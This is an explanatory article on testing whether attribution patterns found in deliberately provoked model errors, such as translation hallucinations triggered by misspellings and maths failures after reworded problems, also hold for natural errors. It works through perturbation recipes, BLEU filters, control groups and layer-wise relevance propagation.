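# Testing whether attribution patterns found in constructed failures hold for natural ones

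## What the method tests and the terms it uses

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input, or each internal part of a model, contributed to one of the model's outputs. Researchers use them to study errors, very often ones they provoked themselves by editing an input until the model went wrong. Provoked errors are easy to produce in quantity, but they may not resemble the errors a model makes on unedited inputs. A researcher who finds a pattern in the attributions of provoked errors therefore has to check whether it also holds for unprovoked ones.

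Machine translation has the fullest worked example. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) shows two bad translations together. The first comes from a short English passage about elections, which an English-Chinese model had translated well. The researchers deleted five letters at random, so that the passage began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", and the model produced a Chinese sentence about the right of administrators to keep or delete comments. The second comes from an unedited German sentence, all in capitals, on everyone's fundamental right to choose a profession, a place of training and a place of work. A German-English model turned it into a string of words that opens with "the privacy of any other claim" and makes no sense as a whole.

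Both outputs are hallucinations, meaning output that is unfaithful to the input. More specifically, they are *detached* hallucinations, in which most of the output has no basis in the source. They look like the same kind of failure from the outside, and the method tests whether they also look alike inside the model. The test needs many examples of each kind, because these two outputs came from different models working on different languages.

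### Why researchers construct failures

Errors this severe are rare in good translation models, so collecting them takes a lot of expert labelling. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had a German-English model translate about 1.3 million clean sentences held out from its training. They used automatic detectors to select 3,415 of the translations for professional translators to label. Only 294 of these were hallucinations, and 60% of the labelled translations were correct. Even after the filtering, this was nearly twelve expert judgements per hallucination.

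How rare hallucinations are depends on the languages involved. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) found hallucination rates well above 10% for some translation directions, mostly where the model was trained on little text in one of the languages. They also noted that hallucinations are much more common in summarisation and question answering than in translation.

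Tests of large language models are often too small to reveal rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests will be missed by about 99 out of 100 tests of a thousand prompts each. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that Williams and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their 2026 simulation of deployment conditions.

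Even a researcher with plenty of labelled natural failures would lack something to compare them with. The German sentence, for example, has no close match that the same model translated correctly. If its attributions look unusual, that may be associated with the failure, or with the capitals, the legal vocabulary or the length. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that compare a "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" one face the same difficulty, because suitable pairs are often hard to build for real-world failures.

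Natural failures also don't come with an obvious trigger that one could remove. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in each of the other target languages. The sentences showed no strong pattern that triggered hallucinations across languages.

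Editing an input avoids all of these problems. The researcher can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows and label the results automatically by comparing them with the original translation, and every failure has a matching success.

### The terms, on one example

A *perturbation* is a deliberate edit to an input, such as deleting the "b" in "Republicans". A *constructed failure* is an error the model makes on a perturbed input after handling the original correctly. A *natural failure* is an error on an input that nobody altered to cause it, like the one on the German sentence.

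A *counterfactual pair* consists of the original input and its perturbed version, together with the model's output on each. In this example, the pair is the correct and misspelled passages about elections with their Chinese translations. It is counterfactual because the translation of the misspelled passage shows what the model would have produced if a few letters of the input had been different. Some studies add a *perturbed control*, a perturbed input on which the model still succeeds, such as a misspelled passage that it translates well. This control helps separate the effect of the misspelling from the signs of the failure.

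A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. A misspelling can therefore change the input more than it seems to, because a common word that was one token may become several unfamiliar ones. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes a new list at every position, using the lists from the layer below. Researchers call the intermediate lists *hidden states*.

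The model uses its last hidden state to compute a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The model adds the chosen token to its output and repeats the calculation, so at each step a translation model uses both the source sentence and the words it has already produced.

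An *attribution* is a set of scores that divides responsibility for one output among input tokens or internal parts. For a single Chinese word in the good translation, it might assign 0.4 to "election", 0.1 to "convention" and the rest to the other source tokens and the Chinese words already in place. (The figures are invented.) In the method that Xu and colleagues used, these shares always add up to one. Tan and colleagues instead divided up a difference between two logits,

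Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token),

which turns the question into why the model preferred this particular mistake to that particular alternative. Their scores can be negative, for tokens that pushed towards the better choice.

An *attribution pattern* is a measurable regularity in attributions that separates failures from successes across many examples, so a single strange-looking heatmap does not count. For example, a few source tokens might receive most of the attribution score in hallucinations, while the score is spread over more tokens in good translations.

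*Transfer* means that a pattern found on constructed failures also separates natural failures from natural successes, without refitting. Suppose a researcher uses misspelled sentences to choose a cut-off for "too concentrated". The pattern transfers if the same cut-off picks out the hallucinations among translations of unedited text. A researcher who adjusts the cut-off on natural failures is looking for a new pattern instead of testing the original.

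In 2022, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins doubted that detection methods from perturbed settings would carry over to unperturbed ones. They tried a rule that earlier researchers had used on text from outside a model's training domain, which flags any translation that shares almost no character sequences with the reference. It flagged only two of their 1.3 million clean examples. The rule uses outputs rather than attributions, but attribution patterns could also fail to carry over, so they need to be tested on natural failures. Xu and colleagues did report that their attribution pattern carried over to natural hallucinations.

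### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic failures

The term "constructed" covers quite different ways of obtaining an error. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, October 2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, sorts benchmarks into three groups by the source of their errors.

In *natural* benchmarks, the model does its ordinary task and annotators look for hallucinations afterwards. *Semi-natural* benchmarks also contain genuine model errors, but their builders arranged or selected the conditions to make errors likely. PsiloQA, for example, withheld the context that a model needed to answer the questions, and HaluEval-Wild picked real user queries that tend to cause errors. In *synthetic* benchmarks, the builders create the errors or the misleading evidence directly. FAVA-Bench, for instance, inserted factual mistakes into text.

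By these definitions, the misspelled passage gives a semi-natural failure, because Xu and colleagues arranged the misspelling but the model produced the sentence about administrators. If they had added that sentence to a good translation by hand, the error would be synthetic. Belikova and Rykov do not discuss this case, and a reader could dispute the classification because they class both HADES and FaithEval as synthetic. The builders of HADES perturbed source text, and those of FaithEval wrote contexts that contradict themselves or leave the question unanswerable. For attribution, though, the model must have made the error itself, because when a person writes the error there is no failing computation to examine.

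Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, show both the appeal and the drawback of synthetic errors. They wanted to detect hallucinations in Sinhala-to-English translations, but no labelled errors existed for that language pair. So they damaged good English translations by swapping names, altering numbers, replacing words with their opposites, and exchanging subjects and objects, so that "The manager contacted the client" became "The client contacted the manager". They also had a model rewrite the English at a setting that makes its word choice more random. This produced 45,000 labelled rows.

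Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector on part of this data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.970 on damaged sentences it had not seen. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A version trained without the Sinhala still reached 0.850, because the damage had left patterns in the English that were unrelated to translation. The researchers say nobody has yet verified whether the detector works on naturally occurring errors.

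The border between natural and semi-natural is also blurred. To find enough hallucinations, Xu and colleagues took text from outside their models' training domain and chose mostly translations with low quality scores. Nobody edited these inputs, so the errors are natural failures in the sense defined above. But the test set as a whole is arguably semi-natural by the same standard as HaluEval-Wild.

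Belikova and Rykov drew a general conclusion about what a detector's score means. They write it, in slightly simplified form, as

S(d; B) = the average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over examples from D.

Here d is the detector, B is the benchmark, D is the benchmark's set of examples, ℓ is the correct label for an example, ℓ̂ is the detector's verdict converted into the benchmark's format, and μ is the measure of agreement between the two. Everything on the right-hand side except the verdict comes from the benchmark. The score therefore describes the detector and benchmark together, and it is a mistake to quote it as a property of the detector alone.

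A transfer test keeps d fixed and replaces a B made of constructed failures with a B made of natural ones, but other things usually change along with the origin of the failures. Xu and colleagues used an automatic comparison of translations to label their constructed failures and human annotators to label their natural ones, and the subject matter of the texts also changed. The proportion of failures can change too. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds they tuned on data with equal numbers of good and bad translations do not suit real output, where hallucinations are far less common. A drop in the score after such a switch is therefore hard to attribute to the perturbations alone.

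### Three claims of different strength

When a pattern passes the test, the weakest claim a researcher can make is that it predicts natural failures. Transfer supports this claim directly, and the claim is enough for someone who wants a working detector.

A stronger claim is that natural failures arise by the same mechanism as the constructed ones. Transfer is not enough to show this, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about behaviour, noting that a model may give the same wrong answer because it underweighted relevant words, overweighted irrelevant ones, or has a bias in its internal representations.

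Some evidence from machine translation suggests that constructed and natural failures have different origins. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that examples a model had memorised in training were far more likely than others to produce hallucinations under perturbation. They linked natural hallucinations to noise in the training corpus, such as source sentences paired with invalid translations. Failures with different origins in training could still involve the same process during translation, but that would need separate evidence.

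The strongest claim is that the pattern shows what causes natural failures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of three rungs: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The rungs show where the causal claim lacks enough evidence, though they do not match the three claims one for one, because the claim of a shared mechanism has no rung of its own.

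A perturbation study changes the model's input, so it can show that deleting letters caused the bad translation. This does not meet the causal standard for the process behind the attribution pattern, because the researcher only observed that pattern. The misspelling may have produced both the concentrated attributions and the bad translation, without either causing the other. To show that the process causes failures, a researcher would have to alter it inside the model and see whether the translations change. To explain the German sentence in particular, the researcher would have to show that the alteration would have corrected that translation.

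Published work often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Xu and colleagues were fairly careful in calling their patterns "symptoms" of hallucination, since this commits them only to the weakest claim and leaves the cause open.

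## Building inputs that make a model fail

To construct failures, a researcher picks *seeds*, which are inputs the model already handles well, and an edit to apply to them. The researcher runs the model on the original and edited versions of each seed, uses an automatic rule to find the edited inputs on which the model failed, and keeps each of these with its original as a counterfactual pair. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described an early method for generating hallucinations, and later translation studies adapted the method.

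Running a model once on the original input and once on the edited one can give a misleading comparison. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can give a good output once and a bad one the next time. Xu and colleagues avoided this with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations at each step (four, in their case) and involves no randomness. Guerreiro and colleagues tried the same kinds of edit on ChatGPT in March 2023, but the service often returned errors when they turned the randomness off, so they used its default settings. Most of the hallucinations they provoked went away when they sampled again from the same input. Such errors may be due to chance and have little to do with the edit. With a model like this, a researcher would need to run each version of the input many times and compare how often the model fails.

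### A recipe for hallucinated translations

Xu and colleagues drew 50,000 sentence pairs at random from the data on which they had trained their translation models, and edited the English side in three ways:

- They misspelled words by deleting characters with a probability of 0.1.
- They title-cased words, giving them a capital first letter, with a probability of 0.1.
- They inserted one random token at the start of the sentence. It came from the 100 most frequent tokens, the 100 least frequent, 100 in between, or the punctuation marks.

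Earlier researchers had found that each of these edits could trigger severe errors. The description doesn't say whether the 0.1 for misspellings applies to each character or each word, so anyone repeating the work would have to decide. In the passage about elections, five of the 25 words lost one letter each. Deleting one character in ten would have removed about 13 of its 132 letters.

The next step was to decide which translations had failed. Nobody could read them all, so Xu and colleagues used BLEU, a score for the overlap between two texts. BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words in the output and asks what share of them also occur in the comparison text. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, then

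BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the comparison text. Suppose the comparison text is "The committee approved the budget" and the output is "The committee approved the plan". Four of the five words match, three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two runs of four. The product is 0.2, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of about 0.67. The output "Councillors passed the budget" is closer in meaning, but it shares no run of three words with the comparison text, so its basic score is zero. BLEU is therefore good at noticing that two texts have nothing in common, and poor at recognising a paraphrase.

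Let y be the human reference translation, y′ the model's translation of the original sentence, x̃ the edited sentence and ỹ the model's translation of it. Xu and colleagues kept a pair if it met three conditions:

BLEU(y, y′) > 0.3

BLEU(y′, ỹ) < 0.03

BLEU(x̃, ỹ) < 0.5

The 0.3 threshold removes seeds that the model translated badly before they were altered. Without it, some of the "constructed" failures would be sentences the model already failed on, with a few letters removed. But the threshold also removes seeds whose translations are good but worded differently from the reference, so the remaining seeds will tend to be sentences with one obvious translation, such as formulaic or very literal ones.

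The 0.03 threshold counts a translation as a failure only if it shares almost nothing with the original translation. This excludes the many edited sentences that led to a wrong name, a missing clause or one invented phrase. The threshold suits a study of detached hallucinations, but it means comparing very good translations with disastrous ones, so any difference in attributions will probably look larger than it would among ordinary errors. A few correct paraphrases could also be counted as failures, though this is unlikely for long sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that this type of rule detects only a drastic change in the translation and never checks directly whether the output is detached from the source.

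The 0.5 threshold filters out outputs that mostly copy the source. Translation models sometimes return the source sentence untranslated, and an English sentence shares almost no words with a Chinese translation, so a copy would pass the 0.03 test. Copying is a failure, but the output comes entirely from the source, so it is the opposite of a detached hallucination. Outputs that copy less of the source can still pass the filter.

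This left 623 pairs from misspelling, 270 from title-casing and 1,307 from insertion, equivalent to 1.2%, 0.5% and 2.6% of 50,000 seeds. These percentages are only a rough guide to how likely each edit is to make the model fail, because Xu and colleagues did not report how many seeds passed the 0.3 threshold or how many versions of each seed they tried. They set the thresholds by inspecting outputs by hand and did not report how often a human reader would agree with the resulting labels.

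They also restricted the pairs to source sentences of length 30 and cut the outputs off at length 15, which let them average attributions position by position. As a result, the data don't cover short sentences or translations that start well and go wrong later. They separated "degenerated" hallucinations, which had at least three more repeated word sequences than the source, from the more fluent ones. This matters for attribution because a model that repeats a phrase may use the same source words each time simply because it is repeating itself.

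Other researchers used the same two-sided filter with different thresholds. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* used an adjusted form of BLEU. Guerreiro and colleagues used spBLEU, which works on fragments of words and is fairer to languages with little training data. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) edited the model's output instead of the source. The table puts all thresholds on a 0-to-1 scale, although the versions of BLEU are not strictly comparable.

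| Study | What the researchers edited | Minimum score for the original translation | Maximum score for the translation after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Source: misspelling, title-casing, insertion | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* | Source: insertion at the start | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Source: misspelling, capitalisation, insertion | 0.09, then the best fifth | 0.03 |
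| Ferrando and colleagues | Output so far | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Guerreiro and colleagues were comparing several models, so they needed seed sentences that all of them could translate. They required every model to pass the minimum, then kept the 20% of sentences with the best average quality. The quality of the original translation correlated only very weakly with hallucination after the edit. This is some evidence that a high threshold doesn't discard most of the potential failures, although they had few failures to measure.

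### Where the seeds come from

A sentence from the training data is a convenient seed because it comes with a reference translation, but the model may have memorised it. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained ten German-English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs, so that some models trained on a given sentence and others did not. A sentence's memorisation value measures how much better it was translated by models that had trained on it than by those that had not. The researchers then took the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common words in turn to the start of each sentence.

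Of the memorised sentences, 51 led to a hallucination at least once, compared with only one of the random sentences. More memorised than random sentences led to hallucinations under every measure of improvement, but the size of the gap varied. It was 42 against 2 with BLEU, and 8 against 4 when only exact matches with the reference counted.

The inputs that fail under an edit are not a random sample of the seeds. Xu and colleagues took their seeds from the training data and kept those whose translations were close to the reference, which memorised sentences easily satisfy. Their constructed failures may therefore include many cases in which an edit disrupted the recall of a memorised translation. Their natural failures came from talks and legislation outside the training domain, where the model should have much less to recall. The effect may be weaker in their English-Chinese model, which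 was trained on 18 million sentence pairs instead of about 100,000, but they did not measure the effect.

Seeds from held-out text avoid the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues used such text for M2M, a family of multilingual translation models, and got very few failures. None of the three M2M models hallucinated on translations from English into the five languages with the most training data. For the languages with the least training data, the highest average rate was about 0.3%. The models, languages and thresholds differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so the seeds may explain only part of the difference in yield.

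### Choosing the edit

Misspellings and stray capitals are the easiest edits to make. A short program can apply them to any text in any amount, human readers still understand the result, and real users make the same mistakes. Their main drawback for attribution is that they change how the sentence splits into tokens, which leaves no simple way to compare the score of "Republicans" in the original with its score in the edited version. The results for M2M suggest that these edits also cause fewer failures as models become more robust.

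Rewording an input, for example by changing the name in a maths problem from Anna to Maria, produces text that could have occurred naturally. If the model fails on the reworded version, that failure is a better stand-in for a natural one than a failure on a sentence full of typing errors. However, it is hard to guarantee that rewording hasn't changed the correct answer. Programs can usually swap names safely, but freer paraphrases need checking, and each mistake in the checking records a correct model answer as a failure.

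A researcher can also keep the original words and add something irrelevant, such as the age of a character's brother in a problem about the price of tickets. The inserted token in the recipe above is the smallest version of this. Because the original words are unchanged, the researcher can compare their attributions one by one and measure how much attribution goes to the addition. But the addition makes the input longer and moves the original words to new positions. Earlier work has found that irrelevant context distracts language models and that longer inputs make their reasoning worse, so a failure could come from the distraction or from the length. Adding harmless text of the same length to other seeds would help separate these two causes.

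The last option is to leave the source untouched and interfere with the output. Because the model also draws on its own earlier words, a researcher can plant a wrong one among them and let the model continue. Ferrando and colleagues planted the token that stands for an unknown word, and counted a hallucination when the result passed the filter in the table. This method is appealing because the source sentence is identical in both members of the pair. It also imitates natural failures, in which one wrong word can cause further errors. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that a model translating into a language it handles poorly may treat its own earlier words as such a disturbance, though they said this needs more research.

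The drawback is that the researcher has written part of the output, in the extreme case the whole beginning of the translation. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier study by Voita, Sennrich and Titov used random beginnings in this way, and call the results "pseudo-hallucinations". The distinction matters because the model relied less on the source in the pseudo-hallucinations but slightly more on it in the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues provoked.

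These edits all start from an input the model handles well. A researcher can also start from a bad behaviour seen in ordinary transcripts and edit the inputs that led to it. In either case, it helps to use several unrelated edits. A pattern that appears after misspelling, title-casing and insertion is less likely to be a quirk of any one of them, although it may still come from the unusual look that all three give the input.

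The failures a researcher gets also depend on the edit, and the same edit can produce different failures in different models. When given inputs edited by Guerreiro and colleagues, conventional translation models often repeated characters endlessly, but ChatGPT never did. It tended to answer in the wrong language, write too much, or explain that it could not translate the sentence. There is no obvious reason why an attribution pattern in one set of failures should appear in the other.

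### Reworded maths problems

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied rewording to language models. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level maths problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the way numbers were written in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or "60%" to "60 percent". They discarded any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous.

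They tested three small models from 2023 and 2024, always letting the model pick its most probable next token so that chance played no part. They counted a *flip* when a model solved the original and failed the reworded version:

flip(q, q′) = 1 if f(q) = a\* and f(q′) ≠ a\*, and 0 otherwise,

where q and q′ are the two versions, f gives the model's answer and a\* is the correct one.

| Model | All pairs | Names changed | Number format changed |
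|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are high for such trivial edits. They are shares of all pairs, so unless a model solved every original, the share of solved problems that it then got wrong is even higher. But two gaps in the reporting make the rates hard to interpret. Han and colleagues do not say how many problems went from wrong to right. If nearly as many did, the edits would be changing which borderline problems the models solve rather than making the models worse. They also do not explain how their checker treated units. If the correct answer was stored as "18" and a model that had read "5 dollars" answered "18 dollars", the checker might have recorded a flip where there was no error in reasoning. This could have inflated the figures for number formats, but it would not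 explain the flips after name changes.

Han and colleagues then used the *logit lens*, which computes logits from an intermediate layer's hidden state as if that layer were the last. This gives the model's provisional prediction at each layer. They found the earliest layer at which the top predictions for the two versions differed. In flipped pairs, that layer came earlier on average than in the other pairs, at 9.1 against 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 against 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 against 19.5 in Qwen. The difference is statistically significant in all three models, but it predicts failure only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.61. A second measure, the share of later layers at which the gap between the two sets of predictions widens, reached an AUROC of 0.68 at best.

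Han and colleagues used *activation patching* on 60 flipped pairs from each model to find where the failures arose. They ran the reworded problem but replaced the hidden states at the changed words with those from the original run, one layer at a time. If this restores the correct answer, the information that caused the error passed through that layer at those words. Patching restored the correct answer for 43 of the 60 failures in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They concluded that the failures are localised in Llama and spread across the network in the other two models.

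In another test, they switched off one component of one layer at a time, either the attention part, which moves information between positions, or the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In Qwen, where patching had fixed nothing, switching off the feed-forward part of one layer or another corrected 29 of the 60 failures. But each failure had 28 chances to recover, one per layer, and there is no figure for how often doing this broke correct answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the recovery reflects the cause of the failures.

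Han and colleagues did not analyse any natural failures. Any original problem that a model got wrong would have provided one on the same kind of text, without new data or labels. They could have checked whether the models' internal behaviour on those problems resembled their behaviour on the flipped ones, at least for measures that do not need a matching original. The study describes how three models fail on reworded problems, but it is unclear whether they fail in the same way on problems that nobody reworded.

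### Separating the edit from the failure

A counterfactual pair differs in two respects. One member has an edited input, and the same member has a wrong output. If its attributions look unusual, either could be responsible. To separate them, a sound design needs four groups. Suppose a researcher gives each output a score for how evenly its attribution is spread over the source, and finds these means (the figures are invented):

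| Group | Input | Output | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | Unedited | Correct | 0.80 |
| Perturbed correct | Edited | Correct | 0.60 |
| Perturbed wrong | Edited | Wrong | 0.45 |
| Natural wrong | Unedited | Wrong | Still to be measured |

A study that compares only the two members of each pair would report a gap of 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. The perturbed control splits this into two parts:

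0.35 = (0.80 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.20 + 0.15.

The edit lowers the score by 0.20 even when the model still succeeds. Among edited inputs, the score is only 0.15 lower when the model fails than when it succeeds, so less than half of the total 0.35 drop is related to failure.

The difference affects where a researcher should set a detector's cut-off. Without the control, the researcher might put it halfway between 0.80 and 0.45, at 0.625. This would flag the typical edited sentence that the model translated correctly. It would also miss the typical natural failure if natural failures show the effect of failing but not that of an edit, because their mean score would then be 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. With the control, the researcher can calculate the 0.65 and set the cut-off at 0.725, halfway between 0.80 and 0.65, before looking at any natural failures. This assumes that the effects of the edit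 and the failure simply add up, which may be false, so the researcher uses the natural group to test it.

The original correct group can serve as the natural successes in that test only if the seeds and the natural failures come from similar text. If the seeds are news and the natural failures are legislation, the researcher also needs correct translations of legislation.

Xu and colleagues did not report a perturbed control, meaning a group of edited sentences that the model still translated well. They compared each hallucination with the translation of the unedited source, and built their detector's training data the same way. Without the control, the gaps they found in the constructed data could partly reflect the edits. They very probably had plenty of material for one, since few of the seeds ended up among the failures, and they needed only a rule for success, such as a BLEU above 0.3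 between the reference and the translation of the edited sentence. Their later test on natural text partly makes up for the missing control, because a pattern that reflected only deleted letters would not help on sentences with no letters deleted.

Han and colleagues compared the flipped pairs with all the other edited pairs, but by their definition the others include problems that the model got wrong both times. The two groups also differ in their mix of edits. Based on the flip rates for Mistral, about 70% of the flipped pairs had a change of number format, compared with about a third of the rest. If a change from "$5" to "5 dollars" disturbs the early layers more than a change of name does, the flipped pairs would diverge earlier on average even if failure had no effect of its own. Comparing flipped and unflipped pairs separately for each type of edit would settle this, but Han and colleagues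 did not report their divergence results that way.

Even a careful comparison between perturbed correct and perturbed wrong inputs is not a randomised experiment, because the researcher can randomise which sentences to edit and which letters to delete, but not which edited sentences the model gets wrong. Those sentences may be longer, contain rarer words, have lost a letter from a more important word, or come from the memorised part of the training data, and any of these could change the attributions as well as the translation. In the invented example, some of the 0.15 may therefore come from differences between the sentences, even though it excludes the average effect of editing.

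Several edits of the same seed can reduce this problem. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, the model hallucinated 431 times on 51 memorised sentences, or about 8 times per sentence out of 30 attempts. It usually didn't hallucinate when the same sentence had a different word at the start, so a researcher could compare the failures and successes for each sentence, after checking that the successes were good translations. Length, topic and degree of memorisation would then be the same in both groups. The inserted words would still differ, and some may affect the attributions more than others, so each word should appear among both the failures and the successes.

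## Measuring attributions and finding a pattern in constructed failures

Once a researcher has counterfactual pairs, they attribute the output tokens in both members of each pair and look for a difference. Xu and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from computer vision. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) had adapted it to translation models in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. LRP passes an output token's logit backward through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input tokens.

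### How LRP divides up a prediction

Each layer of a network consists of many small units called *neurons*, and each neuron holds one number. LRP gives every neuron a *relevance*, meaning its share of the responsibility for the logit. The *conservation rule* keeps the total the same at every layer:

f = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾

Here f is the logit, Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the relevance of neuron i at layer l, and layer 1 is the input. Total relevance is the same at every layer, so the input scores are shares of the prediction. Voita and colleagues set the logit to 1 because only the proportions matter.

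To move down one layer, each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Let zᵢⱼ be the amount that neuron i adds to neuron j, which is the value of i times the weight of the connection. Some of these amounts are positive and some negative, and the rule treats them separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Rᵢ←ⱼ is the part of j's relevance that j passes down to i, z⁺ keeps only the positive amounts, and z⁻ only the negative ones. A neuron's relevance is the sum of everything it receives from the layer above. Voita and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive amounts count.

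Suppose the logit of a Chinese word depends on two neurons, A and B, which add 3 and 1 to it. A then gets a relevance of 0.75 and B gets 0.25. Neuron A receives 2 from the source word "election", 1 from the previous Chinese word, and −1 from "convention". Neuron B receives 1 from "convention" and 1 from the previous Chinese word. The rule gives these scores:

| Input token | From A | From B | Total |
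|---|---|---|---|
| "election" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "convention" | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Previous Chinese word | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

"Convention" pushed neuron A down but receives no relevance from it. If α and β had both been 1/2, half of A's relevance (0.375) would have gone to "convention", which is three times its total in the table. Voita and colleagues tried that setting and dropped it because the heatmaps did not look reasonable, not because a test showed that another setting describes the model better.

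The full formula also adds each neuron's bias, a constant that does not depend on the input, to the sums. Some of the relevance then goes to positive biases, so the token shares add up to exactly 1 only if the calculation redistributes that part to the tokens.

The rule works for any layer that adds up separate contributions and then applies a simple function to the sum. Some parts of a Transformer, the standard architecture for translation models, do not have this form. One is the *softmax* in the attention mechanism, which turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1, so that raising one weight lowers the others. For such an operation g, Voita and colleagues used a straight-line approximation:

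zᵢⱼ = g(0)/n + (∂g/∂xᵢ) × xᵢ

The derivative measures how fast g changes with input i, and the formula divides g(0), the value of g when all the inputs are zero, equally among the n inputs. The earlier rule was then applied to the resulting amounts. The split in these layers is approximate because a straight line follows a curve well only near the point where the two touch. The formula also uses the zero vector as a point of comparison.

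A translation model has two halves. The *encoder* processes the source sentence, and the *decoder* produces the translation, drawing on the encoder's final output at each of its own layers. LRP starts in the decoder. At every decoder layer some relevance passes into the encoder, and the calculation follows that part down to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the *target prefix*, meaning the words the model has already produced. At output step t,

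Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₜ₎ Rₜ(yⱼ) = 1,

where the xᵢ are source tokens and the yⱼ are prefix tokens. The first sum is the *source contribution*. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source contribution is 1.

Because of this constraint, the source contribution is relative. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 may mean that the source mattered more or that the prefix mattered less. The contribution does not measure how confident the model was or whether it used the source correctly.

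The source contribution also varies within good translations. Voita and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 English-French sentence pairs of equal length, using a model trained on a million pairs. The contribution fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the final, end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data relied more on the source, and at each step they concentrated on fewer source tokens. A researcher therefore has to compare failures and successes from the same model at the same output positions, or a difference in length or training could look like a sign of failure.

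### From shares to a few numbers

For a source of 30 tokens and an output of 15, LRP produces 450 source scores per translation. A researcher needs to boil these down to a few numbers. Take an invented case with four source tokens and three output steps, in which each row gives the four tokens' shares of the source contribution:

| Output step | Healthy translation | Failed translation |
|---|---|---|
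| 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

In the healthy translation the model moves through the source sentence, while in the failed one it depends mostly on the first token throughout. Xu and colleagues first defined a *normalised source contribution* for each source token:

R̄(xᵢ) = (1/T) Σₜ [n × Rₜ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ)]

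T is the number of output steps and n is the number of source tokens. Dividing by the source contribution removes the prefix from the comparison, and multiplying by n makes the average score 1 for any sentence length. In the healthy translation, the first source token scores 4 × (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 1.2. The four source tokens score 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8 in the healthy translation and 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in the failed one.

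The *High-Contribution Ratio* is the share of source tokens whose score exceeds a threshold λ₀:

r(λ₀) = (number of tokens with R̄(xᵢ) > λ₀) / n

With a threshold of 0.5, all four tokens pass in the healthy translation but only one does in the failed translation, so the ratios are 1.0 and 0.25.

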